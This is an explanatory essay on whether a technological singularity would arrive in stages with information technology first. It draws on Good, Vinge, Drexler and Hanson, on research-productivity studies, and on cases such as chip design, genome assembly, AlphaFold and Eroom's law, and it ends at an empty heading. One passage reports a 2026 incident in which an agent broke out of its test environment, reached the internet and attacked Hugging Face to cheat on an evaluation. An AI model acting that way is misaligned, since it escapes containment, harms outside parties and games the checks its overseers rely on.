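# Will the singularity come in stages, with information technology first?

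## What would it mean for the singularity to come in stages?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which greater-than-human intelligence drives technological change much faster than before. The intelligence might belong to machines, or to people whose minds are enhanced by machines or biology. Writers disagree about how sudden the change must be to count as a singularity. Many accounts treat it as a single transition, but on the staged view, information technology would advance first. In this stage, AI or human-machine combinations would greatly raise our ability to handle complexity, making other transformative technologies achievable afterwards.

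Molecular nanotechnology is programmable manufacturing that would build large products by placing molecules precisely. The engineer Eric Drexler popularized the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, but it remains a proposal. Most people now use "nanotechnology" much more broadly, to mean almost any work with very small structures, including coatings and computer chips.

Radical life extension means lengthening healthy human life far beyond its present maximum. A medicine that added only a few years to the average lifespan would not count.

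### From Good's explosion to Vinge's singularity

The idea that technology speeds up its own progress is older than the computer. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 generalised from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a "Law of Acceleration" and later predicted that progress would become a vertical line by 2025 at the latest. The word "singularity" entered the subject through a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann, which his colleague Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958.

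The British statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and described the first ultraintelligent machine as the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to control it.

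Good's contemporary B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since having children is an easier way to produce human brains. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be a waste of money, but replied that whoever could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent machine for about double the cost. He wrongly predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century.

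Two details in Good's writing point towards stages. Good expected people and computers in very close partnership to do the best intellectual work until the machine existed. Good (1962) had earlier predicted that a machine able to redesign itself would bring "an explosive development in science", which would spread the benefits well beyond computing.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its present name and a wider footing. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

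- computers that become superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that do so together with their users
- interfaces so intimate that the person using one counts as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human brain

The first three routes depend on better computer hardware, and Vinge concluded from the hardware trend that the event would probably occur between 2005 and 2030. Having several routes was a reason for confidence, since the others would remain open if one failed. Vinge called the network and interface routes intelligence amplification, which means raising human mental ability instead of building separate machine minds. He thought this was very likely the easier approach.

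Vinge argued by analogy that smarter minds would speed up everything else. Animals solve most of their problems no faster than natural selection can, because each experiment has to happen in the real world. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran those trials at far higher speeds would open a comparable gap between themselves and us. Later arguments rely heavily on this analogy. An obvious weakness is that mental trials are only as good as the model of the world they use, so where that model is poor, someone still has to do the experiment.

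### A word with several meanings

Later writers broadened the term. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings, including accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, the point on a long S-shaped curve where progress begins to slow, and infinite progress in a finite time, which hardly anyone defends. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher Chalmers (2010), reduces the meanings to three: a loose sense, in which ever faster change has unpredictable results; a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence become infinite; and a moderate "core" sense, which is Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite. The staged view is closest to the core sense but slightly broader, because people joined to machines could also bring about the first stage.

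Yudkowsky (2007), a theorist of AI risk, sorted singularity thinking into three schools: accelerating change, the "event horizon" and the intelligence explosion. Their strong versions conflict, though their cautious versions support one another. Nobody can predict the inventions of 2099 from a smooth exponential curve if smarter minds will have changed the curve by then, or if nobody can guess what such minds would do. A staged account is a guess about what follows the arrival of superhuman intelligence, so anyone who accepts the strong form of the event horizon, as Vinge was inclined to, cannot consistently predict that nanotechnology and long life come next.

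### Four claims in one

The staged view combines four claims that are easier to test separately. Each could be false even if at least some of the others are true.

| Claim | Content | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Information technology matures before the later technologies | A working molecular factory appears while AI is still much weaker than people |
| Cause | The later technologies need the first stage, or would come much later without it | They arrive by a route that owes AI very little |
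| Sufficiency | Once the first stage exists, the later technologies follow | Superhuman AI exists for generations, and people still age and die on the old schedule |
| Spacing | The gap between first stage and later technologies is long enough to count as a stage | Everything arrives within a few weeks |

People most easily confuse order with cause. Suppose AI overtakes the best human scientists in 2030, and a drug that doubles healthy human life reaches the market in 2045. Suppose also that the drug came from a study of long-lived animals that began in 2005, that the biologists spent most of the forty years waiting for the animals to grow old, and that AI did little more than edit the final report. The dates would fit the staged view, but the drug would have arrived in 2045 without AI, so the first stage would not have caused the second. A timeline alone therefore cannot establish cause.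 That requires evidence about what would have happened without the first stage.

The strict form of the causal claim is that the later technologies are impossible without the first stage, so the first stage must come first. The weaker form is that they would only come much later without it, so a lucky laboratory could still develop them before the first stage.

The closer intelligence comes to being all that nanotechnology or longer life requires, the sooner they would follow the information technology stage, and at the limit the stages merge. A defender of stages therefore has to argue that better thinking is the main thing these technologies lack, but that something slower (experiments, factories, clinical trials) would still delay them for years after the thinking is available. How long the gap must be is partly a matter of choice. Sandberg distinguishes singularities that happen on the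 timescales of computers, hardware development, humans and history. A gap of years seems a fair minimum, since it would give people time to notice the first stage and respond to it.

Chalmers treats the argument for superintelligence in a similar way. He argues that there will be AI as intelligent as humans, soon afterwards AI more intelligent than any human, and soon after that AI as far above us as we are above mice. "Soon" can mean decades, and each step allows for "defeaters" such as a war or a decision to stop. A critic has to choose which step to reject. But the argument ends at superintelligence. Chalmers mentions a cure for all known diseases among the potential benefits without arguing for it. This is common in the literature, where authors defend the intelligence explosion at length but take sufficiency more or less for granted.

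No single writer appears to have defended all four claims. Vinge, for example, made strong claims about sufficiency, expecting developments that people had placed a million years away to come within a century and listing immortality among the things that would become achievable. Vinge's position on cause was more qualified. In a 1998 reply to critics, Vinge agreed that nanotechnology without superintelligence would not produce a singularity, because tools and design problems would become so complex that progress as a whole would level off. This is very close to the staged view's central idea about complexity, but it allows for nanotechnology to arrive first and then stall. On spacing, Vinge disagreed with the staged view. The 1993 essay has the human era ending perhaps "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the decisive event, and in 1998 Vinge still expected a superfast transition while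 hoping for a slow one for safety's sake.

### The rival pictures

Four rivals deny different parts of this.

Another technology might come first. The inventor Ray Kurzweil puts genetics first in his order of revolutions, and molecular manufacturing might come before AI and supply the hardware for it.

The technologies might advance together, each helping the others, with no clear first stage. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, moved partway toward this view. He described the various paths to superhuman intelligence as "concurrent and interacting" and compared the coming era to the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of complex animals appeared in a geologically short time.

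The singularity might be one sudden event. In the strong version of the intelligence explosion that Yudkowsky describes, each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, like fissions in a chain reaction, and progress then runs at the speed of transistors. Information technology would still come first, but by a margin too small to matter.

There might also be no singularity, a possibility Vinge took seriously. In his scenario, engineers fail to automate design, hardware stops improving, and the world enjoys a golden age that is also the end of progress. In 1998 he added a half-joking law that software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness, so each tenfold gain in hardware yields the same small improvement in software. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes between believers and sceptics about transformative AI depend more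 on how people interpret the history of technology than on facts about the machines. That was a fair description in January 2025, but much more evidence about the machines has emerged since.

### Altman's sequence, eighteen months on

The best-known recent statement of a sequence comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman (2025) wrote that the takeoff had started and gave dates for its stages. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had begun to do real cognitive work in 2025. Systems that can work out novel insights would likely follow in 2026, and robots able to do tasks in the real world might come in 2027. To illustrate how fast progress might be by 2035, he wrote that "maybe" a major breakthrough in materials science one year would be followed by high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces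 the next.

Altman makes three of the four claims, at least in outline. He names intelligence and energy as the fundamental limits on progress so far, which is a version of the cause claim. He says that with both in abundance, and good governance, "we can theoretically have anything else". This is the sufficiency claim, with abundant energy and good governance added as conditions. He also says the singularity "happens bit by bit", which is at least compatible with the spacing claim. He does not mention molecular nanotechnology or radical life extension. He does mention brain-computer interfaces, but as something abundant intelligence might deliver, whereas Vinge saw a close link between brain and computer as a way of reaching superhuman intelligence.

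As of December 2026, two of the four steps have happened. The first was hardly a forecast, since Altman was describing the year in progress. Agents also took time to spread after they arrived. According to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026), Altman recalled in early December that developers were using models for some coding at the start of 2026, but that using them to build entire applications was not yet mainstream.

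The second step was a real prediction, and it came true on time. In 2026, AI systems solved some of the hardest open problems in mathematics and produced new knowledge. Altman remarked on the same occasion that few people had expected this in January. It is strong evidence that machines can do original intellectual work, but weaker evidence for the staged view as a whole, because a proof needs no laboratory, factory or patients, and a computer can check it.

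The robots are not expected until 2027, and the interfaces not until 2035, if at all. So both achievements so far are in information technology, and the steps that would extend the sequence to physical things have not happened yet.

"We are now, like, in the singularity," Sam Altman told a podcast in July 2026, and Elon Musk wrote much the same on X. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) noted that Altman spoke days after OpenAI's technology had hacked another company. In that incident, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an internal evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not the singularity, because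 the models were still pursuing a task that people had set, they could not sustain themselves, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

Much of this disagreement is about what "singularity" means. Altman has a case if it means a gradual speeding-up in which each wonder soon becomes routine, while Jackson has one if it requires machines that set their own goals. Good's sense of the word also requires more than Altman's, because it needs machines that design their own successors. In 2025 Altman claimed only "a larval version" of that, with people using AI tools to build better AI.

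Altman's most recent proposal bears on how far apart the stages would be. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Altman called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, to be loosened as safety measures earn confidence and human capabilities grow. OpenAI disclosed at the same time that in September it had temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models to work on safety and security. The older literature mostly tries to forecast the length of the first stage, treating it as a fact about technology. If developers or governments adopted and enforced such limits, the length would depend partly on their decisions.

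## Why might better handling of complexity have to come first?

Better handling of complexity might have to come first because some technologies have so many interacting parts that people could not design them unaided, or could do so only over an enormous span of time. Tools that help people keep track of more parts, or that do some of the designing, raise the limit on how complex a technology people can design. Technologies above the old limit therefore have to come after the tools.

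The argument works only if complexity is what holds those technologies back. If a longevity drug is delayed mainly by a thirty-year trial, a better designer will not make it available much sooner.

### Engelbart's tools for making better tools

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who later invented the computer mouse, worked out the part of the argument that concerns tools. He observed that the complexity of human problems was growing faster than population or economic output. He defined augmenting intellect as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for the purpose at hand, and solve it. The gain might be a quicker or better solution, or a solution to a problem that had "seemed insoluble".

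Engelbart argued that people can take only small mental steps, so they solve a large problem by breaking it into manageable pieces. Physical tools, language, methods and training help them do this. Someone with an ordinary human brain but no experience of modern life could not drive through traffic or request a library book, because they would not have learned the steps that make up these tasks.

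A small improvement in one tool can lead to many other changes. Engelbart imagined a typewriter with a pen-like reader that could copy any typed passage in one sweep. Redrafting would take little effort, so a writer could put down thoughts in any order and rearrange them later. Keeping more elaborate files would then become practical, and those files would support more elaborate ways of working.

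Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers. A program is easy to test, since it either works or fails, and the people building the new tools were programmers, so each improvement would help them make the next one. He called this the "regenerative feature" of the plan and advised going for the quickest gains first. The loop resembles Good's intelligence explosion, except that people remain part of it.

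Engelbart thought people's effectiveness was unlikely to be "intelligence limited", and that better organisation of the abilities they already had could take them a long way. He did not name any particular technology that would have to wait for better tools, but Drexler and Vinge did.

### Designs beyond human designers

By the time Drexler wrote *Engines of Creation*, engineers had software that could turn a description of a chip's function into a detailed layout with little human help. Drexler was more impressed by EURISKO, a program by the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb. Lenat gave it the two hundred pages of rules for a futuristic naval war game. EURISKO designed fleets and tested them in simulated battles overnight, and Lenat culled the results each morning. He won the American national tournament with the resulting fleets in 1981 and again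 in 1982, after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit.

Drexler expected engineers to set broader and broader goals for automated design systems and to leave more of the design to them. He expected the systems to invent molecular machines, speeding the arrival of the first assembler (a molecular-scale machine that builds things by positioning molecules), and eventually to surpass human designers. EURISKO is weak evidence for this because its designs were for a war game. The game has complete written rules, so a simulator can evaluate every design correctly, whereas simulations of molecules are approximations.

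Drexler's clearest argument about complexity concerns cell repair machines, proposed devices about the size of bacteria or viruses that would enter cells and fix molecular damage. He thought they would be easier to build than to program. The programs would need detailed information about hundreds of kinds of cells and hundreds of thousands of kinds of molecules, and would have to work out how to repair whatever damage the machines found. Even if human engineers needed a million years for the job, as he imagined a pessimist might guess, he argued that an AI working a million times faster would finish it in a year. He based the factor of a million on a rough comparison of electronic circuits with nerve cells.

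This claim is about speed and doesn't rule out people developing cell repair without AI, though Drexler's hundred-year estimate assumes that they already have assemblers to build their instruments. He was also more confident about assemblers than about AI, because he believed that protein design offered a sure route to assemblers, while genuine AI would need new science. So in Drexler's view, AI would speed up the development of the first assembler but contribute more to the complicated things people could do with assemblers afterwards.

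In a passage that the economist Robin Hanson later quoted, Vinge made the stronger claim that without superhuman intelligence, programs "would never get beyond a certain level of complexity". When Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the singularity on an email list, Vinge ranked failure to manage complexity as the second most likely outcome, behind a very fast takeoff.

Vinge developed this scenario in a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. According to a summary by the Long Now Foundation (2007), it comes about mainly because software continually fails to keep up with hardware. Strong AI never arrives, and neither do general-purpose assemblers, which would depend on something like AI "for their greatest success". Materials research then stagnates, partly because it lacks new generations of computers to support it. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage keeps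 improving the longest, as one would expect if complexity is the obstacle.

Software has not stalled in this way, partly because engineers stopped writing all the complexity themselves. A neural network has a fairly regular structure and gets most of its detailed behaviour from training on data, so engineers can build it without understanding everything it does. People of ordinary intelligence built these systems, which counts against the idea that only superhuman minds could get past the limit. This is consistent with Engelbart's weaker claim that better tools and methods can raise that limit.

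### Signs that research is getting harder

If complexity is a growing obstacle, its effects should be visible long before progress stops. The economist Benjamin Jones (2009) looked for them in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*. The burden of knowledge is the growing amount a researcher must learn to reach the frontier of a field. In Jones's model, inventors can respond by studying longer or specializing more narrowly. Those who specialize more narrowly then have to work in larger teams.

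Jones tested the model on American patents from 1975 to 1999, with birth dates for tens of thousands of the inventors. Three trends matched its predictions:

- Age at first invention rose by about 0.6 years per decade.
- Team size rose by about 17% per decade.
- The probability that an inventor switched fields fell by about 6% per decade.

Cheaper communication could explain the larger teams, but it would not explain why inventors started later. Jones also found more teamwork and specialisation in fields with deeper knowledge, which he measured by how many earlier patents a new patent built on, directly or indirectly. This makes the burden of knowledge a more convincing explanation than a general fashion for teamwork.

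Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated how much more research the same progress now takes. (This Jones is Charles Jones, another economist.) They started from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

They calculated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, or roughly 35% growth a year. That rate held fairly steady from the early 1970s to 2014, while the research effort behind it grew 18-fold, so by this measure each researcher was contributing about an eighteenth as much as before. Crop yields also grew steadily while research effort rose. For the American economy overall, research effort had to double about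 every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

These figures do not show why research became harder. Complexity is one possible reason, but researchers may also have used up the easiest ideas first, and chips became more expensive to improve as their parts approached the size of atoms. Researchers also became more productive if progress is counted in transistors instead of percentages, because a 35% gain added vastly more transistors in 2014 than in 1971. Both studies found that progress required more and more resources, which people kept providing, but neither found a ceiling.

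### Does AI lighten the burden of knowledge?

AI could help people reach the frontier of knowledge sooner, or it could hold the knowledge so that nobody has to learn it all.

Hao, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million research papers had used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. At Jones's rate of 0.6 years per decade, that would reverse the delay built up over more than twenty years. The comparison is loose because leading a project is a different milestone from a first patent. AI also may not be the cause, since ambitious scientists may have been quicker to take it up.

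But the same study found that with the adoption of AI, the range of topics scientists studied shrank by almost 5% and their engagement with one another's work fell by 22%. This is probably because AI draws researchers towards questions with plenty of data. If so, it lightens the burden mostly in fields that already have that data, and may help much less in a new field with few measurements.

*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang, Ginsparg and colleagues, 2025) is more encouraging about breadth. Across three large collections of preprints, which are papers posted before formal review, the study found that researchers who used language models produced more papers and drew on a more diverse earlier literature. Individual scientists can read more widely this way even while their field crowds into fewer topics. But readers also have more papers to sort through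 and fewer quick ways to do it, because the study found that polished writing had become an unreliable sign of quality.

Both studies mostly concern tools weaker than those of late 2026. The mathematical results of 2026 are better examples of the second kind of help, because AI systems found the proofs themselves. When a computer can check the answer, nobody needs to master the field before the result is found. Most of biology and engineering has no such check, so someone still has to know enough to judge whether a proposal is worth testing.

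### Hanson's objection

Hanson replied to Vinge in 1998 that humanity collectively has no limit on the complexity it can handle, even if each person does. Groups already understand things that none of their members understand and run systems that no single member could run. Individual limits are therefore no reason to expect progress to halt without superhuman minds. Jones's later findings of larger teams and narrower specialists fit this argument well, since that is how a group would get around an individual's limits.

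Damien Sullivan, who took part in the exchange among Finney and colleagues, had heard that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. Companies could already make things too complex for any one person to understand, because literacy, reliable contracts and prices let people combine their work. He suggested that by that standard the singularity had already happened or was under way. If the first stage means only a large rise in our ability to handle complexity, it may have begun with writing and money, centuries before computers.

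Hanson's second point was that computers and better communications had made engineers far more capable over the decades, yet Moore's law had not sped up, because the design problems became harder as the engineers improved. More generally, a one-time cut in the cost of calculation should produce a one-time jump in output, but need not make output grow faster from then on.

He argued in the email debate that the world's population had tripled since 1930 with no matching change in how quickly computer hardware improved. He also doubted that doubling the number of hardware researchers would halve the doubling time, and asked whether anyone had figures. Some 22 years later, Bloom and colleagues published figures that support him. Research effort had increased 18-fold, while the pace of Moore's law had stayed about the same.

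### What groups cannot easily divide

Larger groups are harder to coordinate. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might need to consult each other, which is 45 for a team of ten and 4,950 for a team of a hundred. Organisations limit this by dividing a product into modules and agreeing how the modules will connect, so that the people designing an aircraft's seats, for example, need to know very little about its engines.

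This works best for things that people design from scratch, because they can choose a structure that divides neatly. It works less well for things they didn't design, such as the chemistry of a cell, which didn't evolve to be split into parts that separate teams could understand. Drexler argued similarly that predicting how a natural protein folds is a hard scientific problem, but that engineers can make their own task easier by designing proteins that fold predictably.

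The complexity argument is therefore stronger for radical life extension than for molecular nanotechnology. Builders of a molecular factory could keep its parts simple and repetitive, but anyone trying to stop ageing has to deal with the human body as it is. Drexler's partial answer was that a body can be ill in many more ways than it can be healthy, so a repair machine could work from a description of healthy tissue and treat any departure from it as damage. That would reduce the knowledge required, but researchers would still have to catalogue hundreds of thousands of kinds of molecules.

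### Slower progress or none

Hanson's point about Moore's law also has a good reply. A steady pace does not show that the tools contributed nothing, because the proper comparison is with engineers working without them. In the debate among Finney and colleagues, Sullivan doubted that anyone could build the chips of 1998 without earlier chips. He thought it could not be done in two years, and might be impossible if keeping track of one processor's design exceeded a human attention span.

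On this view, hardware would have fallen behind without better tools, which supports the causal claim. This is not evidence for an explosion, though, because each improvement in the tools went into solving the next, harder problem. Sullivan saw no reason to expect anything faster than ordinary exponential growth.

Hal Finney, another participant, thought that computers might not yet have been powerful enough to make a difference, and that past trends would be a poor guide if machines came to do thousands or millions of times as much thinking as all of humanity. This is a fair objection to Hanson's evidence, because an 18-fold rise over four decades is growth of about 7% a year, which is weak evidence of what a sudden thousandfold rise would do. Hanson replied that even if total computing power were what mattered, present trends would give a doubling time of perhaps two years, and he was not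 sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

None of this evidence shows that any technology is too complex for organised human beings with unlimited time. The burden of knowledge is also not about to make research careers impossible. If the delay before a first invention kept growing by 0.6 years per decade, it would take more than six centuries to use up a forty-year career.

People would run short of researchers well before they met a design that no group could handle. If research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant, it must grow about 200-fold in a century. Roughly one American worker in a hundred is a researcher, so even if every worker became one, the country would reach only about half of that. Recruiting from the rest of the world would postpone the shortage, but growth would eventually slow, which would delay the later technologies. This supports the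 weaker form of the causal claim, though for a different reason than Vinge's.

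## Has computing opened up other technologies before?

Computing has opened up other technologies, though not all the ones people hoped it would. Engineers could not have designed chips with billions of parts without computers, and biologists relied on them to assemble large genomes and predict the shapes of millions of proteins. The main counterexample is drug research, which became about a hundred times less productive per dollar between 1950 and 2010, while computers improved enormously.

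The tools in these cases were much weaker than the AI of the first stage, so the cases test the causal claim only on a small scale. But unlike forecasts, they sometimes show how far people got without the computing.

### Chips too large to draw

The Zilog Z80, a popular 1976 processor, had about 8,500 transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. Engineers could still draw a chip of that size largely by hand. Motorola's 68000, released three years later, had tens of thousands of transistors. According to *Quantum Chip Paradigm Framework* (2026), the 68000 was already close to the limits of manual design, and chips on that scale came to need software for layout, timing and error checking.

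Better design methods were part of the solution. The computer scientists Carver Mead and Lynn Conway reduced the geometry of chips to a few simple rules. *Workshops on Extreme Scale Design Automation (ESDA) Challenges and Opportunities* (2020) notes that these rules let people who were not experts on transistors lay out working circuits. Engineers also began to use standard cells, ready-made blocks that each perform one small logical function. *From Electronic Design Automation to Building Design Automation* (2023) explains that these cells separated logic design from transistor design.

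Software could then take over most of the detail. An engineer now writes a text description of what the circuit should do, and a synthesis program turns it into a network of cells. *The Dawn of AI-Native EDA* (2024) divides this into three steps:

1. Elaboration translates the text into generic logic.
2. Optimisation rearranges the logic to save space, time or power.
3. Technology mapping chooses cells that a particular factory can make.

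Other programs place the cells and draw the wires between them. Verification programs check that the optimised circuit does the same thing as the original, so engineers can catch mistakes before they pay for a chip.

If a person could place and check one transistor a minute, the Z80 would take about 140 hours, but a chip with a billion transistors would take more than 8,000 working years. Ten thousand people could finish it within a year, and sooner if they copied repetitive parts such as memory. But at one mistake per million transistors, the chip would contain a thousand mistakes, and they would have to find them all by hand. Hanson's point that groups can handle what individuals cannot is not much help here. Today's largest chips have many billions of transistors, and it is hard to believe that any organisation could have designed them on paper.

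This is the best historical case for the strict form of the causal claim, but here computing made more computing possible rather than a quite different technology. That is closer to Engelbart's loop, in which people use each generation of tools to build the next.

In the Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI* (2009), J. Storrs Hall, an engineer who writes about nanotechnology, saw chip design as a success for Drexler's prediction about automated design. Hall judged that the prediction had come true so soon and so accurately that people by then took it for granted. In the 1990s, Hall wrote a program that designed microprocessors from a list of the instructions they should carry out, and people were already starting to call such work "design automation" instead of AI.

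Hall was right about design automation. Software has designed very complex chips, but for factories that already existed. Drexler's prediction was about molecular machines, which nobody has a factory to build, so the part of the prediction that matters most to the staged view remains untested.

### Putting a genome back together

Laboratories read DNA in short stretches because no machine can read a human chromosome from end to end. They then have to work out how the stretches fit together, a task that *Beyond the Human Genome Project* compares to a jigsaw puzzle.

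In whole-genome shotgun sequencing, a laboratory breaks many copies of the genome at random and reads both ends of each fragment. *Improving Phrap-Based Assembly of the Rat Using "Reliable" Overlaps* says that reads are typically up to 1,000 bases (letters of DNA) long and that a typical base appears in seven to thirteen reads. Because the copies break in different places, the end of one read often matches the beginning of another. *Comparing De Novo Genome Assembly* describes the simplest assembly programs, which find the two reads with the best overlap, merge them, put the result back among the reads and repeat until nothing more will merge.

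Assembling a genome from reads is difficult because genomes contain many near-identical passages, so two reads can match perfectly and still come from different places. Programs catch some of these false matches by using paired ends, which are reads from the two ends of the same DNA fragment and must lie a roughly known distance apart.

People cannot do this by hand because it requires too many comparisons. Covering a bacterial genome of 1.8 million bases seven times takes about 25,000 reads of 500 bases, which form some 310 million pairs. A person comparing one pair a second without sleeping would need ten years. For the three billion bases of the human genome, at tenfold coverage, the same method would take 57 million years. Programs take shortcuts that people could also use, but people would still have sixty million reads to sort.

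History strongly suggests that biologists needed better software to sequence larger genomes. In 1982 Frederick Sanger's group used random fragments to sequence a virus with 48,502 bases. *Microbial genome sequencing* reports that whole-genome sequencing stayed at about that size until 1995, even though laboratory technology improved, because nobody had adequate software for assembling more fragments. Biologists then used a new program to sequence the bacterium *Haemophilus influenzae*.

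The second points to a weaker claim. *Challenges, Solutions, and Quality Metrics of Personal Genome Assembly* describes the slower method that the public Human Genome Project started with in 1990. Its laboratories cut the genome into pieces of about 150,000 bases, copied each piece in bacteria and read along it step by step. This was extremely laborious, but it replaced one enormous assembly problem with thousands of small ones. The company Celera started a competing project in 1998 using the whole-genome shotgun method. Both groups had working drafts by 2001.

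People would probably have obtained a human genome without the most demanding software, though the public project cost $3 billion and used computers too. But they could not have cheaply sequenced thousands of species and millions of patients. In this case computing mainly made the technology arrive sooner and become affordable.

### Protein shapes without the laboratory

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. For decades biologists could find these shapes reliably only by experiment, for example by growing crystals of a protein and scattering X-rays from them. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) puts the cost at $100,000 or more per structure and the time at months to years. Half a century of this work produced about 130,000 unique structures, less than 0.1% of known proteins.

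AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. It first looks for related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close together in the folded protein. A neural network combines these clues with patterns it learned from experimental structures to predict the position of every atom except hydrogen, and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

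The evidence for AlphaFold's accuracy comes from CASP, a contest held every two years in which groups predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. Assessors score the predictions out of 100 and treat 90 as equal to experiment. Up to 2016, winning teams rarely averaged above 40. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 nearly 90 in 2020. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reported a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

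Use of AlphaFold spread quickly. By September 2026, Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offered more than 260 million predictions. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) estimated in *AI in Science* that 218,000 articles had used AlphaFold 2 in some way in their methods. In August 2026, Randolph reported in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that the system had largely accomplished its task.

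Without AlphaFold, laboratories could still have determined the structure of almost any particular protein that mattered enough, but not of all proteins. Hill and Stein counted about 61,600 distinct experimental entries over a little more than seven years. At that pace, 200 million structures would take over 20,000 years, and at $100,000 each they would cost $20 trillion. But AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades collecting. A similar program in 1975 would have had almost no structures to learn from, however fast the computer.

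AlphaFold has affected later research less than one might expect from the number of its predictions. Hill and Stein found that laboratories kept solving structures at almost the same rate as before, often using AlphaFold's predictions as a starting point. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45–49% more experimental structures, but this may be because busier or more ambitious researchers adopted it. Hill and Stein's finding is better evidence of the effect on the field as a whole.

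Hill and Stein also compared proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold with those that did. Basic research on the first group rose by 15–40% relative to the second. In one example, AlphaFold revealed the structure of a little-known sperm protein, which helped biologists work out how sperm and egg recognise each other in zebrafish, though they still needed experiments to confirm the idea. Hill and Stein found no sign that early drug research had moved towards the newly revealed proteins, but the public data they used leave out much of what companies do.

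### Cheaper tools, dearer drugs

Drug companies have used computers for decades. They also gained from cheap DNA sequencing, automated testing of chemicals and better ways to find protein structures. Yet *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, by Scannell, recounts that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted research dollars fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving roughly every nine years. Scannell and colleagues named the trend Eroom's law in 2012. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards.

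As a joke against Kurzweil, Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry* extended the trend to an "anti-singularity" in 2329, when a new drug would cost more than the world's economic output.

The decline in drug approvals per dollar stopped around 2010. The FDA, the American regulator, had been approving 20 to 30 novel drugs a year. That number has since roughly doubled, and was 46 in 2025. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* found that inflation-adjusted spending rose by only 26–28% between 2008 and 2019. Approvals per dollar may therefore have risen by about half, a small recovery after a hundredfold fall. Half of the 2025 approvals were for rare diseases, so each new drug tends to help fewer people.

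The average cost of bringing a drug to launch at the largest companies has kept rising, from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025, according to Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*. The report attributes the increase to more complicated trials and patients who are harder to recruit.

Scannell's explanation starts with the industry's success. Old drugs become cheap when their patents expire, so a new one has to beat a good, inexpensive rival. Companies therefore move on to diseases that earlier research failed to treat, such as advanced Alzheimer's. These are often the diseases for which laboratory tests are worst at predicting what will work in patients.

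Faster testing does not make up for this. Suppose 10 of 10,000 chemicals would work in patients. A good laboratory test passes 9 of those and 1% of the useless ones, so about one in 12 chemicals that reach human trials will work. A poor test passes 5 of the good ones and 20% of the useless ones, so only about one in 400 will work. If computers and robots let a company run the poor test on ten times as many chemicals, it will find ten times as many good ones, but the odds of success in each expensive human trial will still be about one in 400.

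As with Moore's law, the trend doesn't prove that computing contributed nothing, because drug research might have declined even faster without computers. Scannell also attributes part of the recovery since 2010 to modern genetics, which depends on assembled genomes and helps researchers match a rare disease to its cause and build a better test for it. But the trend is strong evidence against a simple version of sufficiency, in which any large gain in computing soon produces better medicine.

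### The wait for productivity

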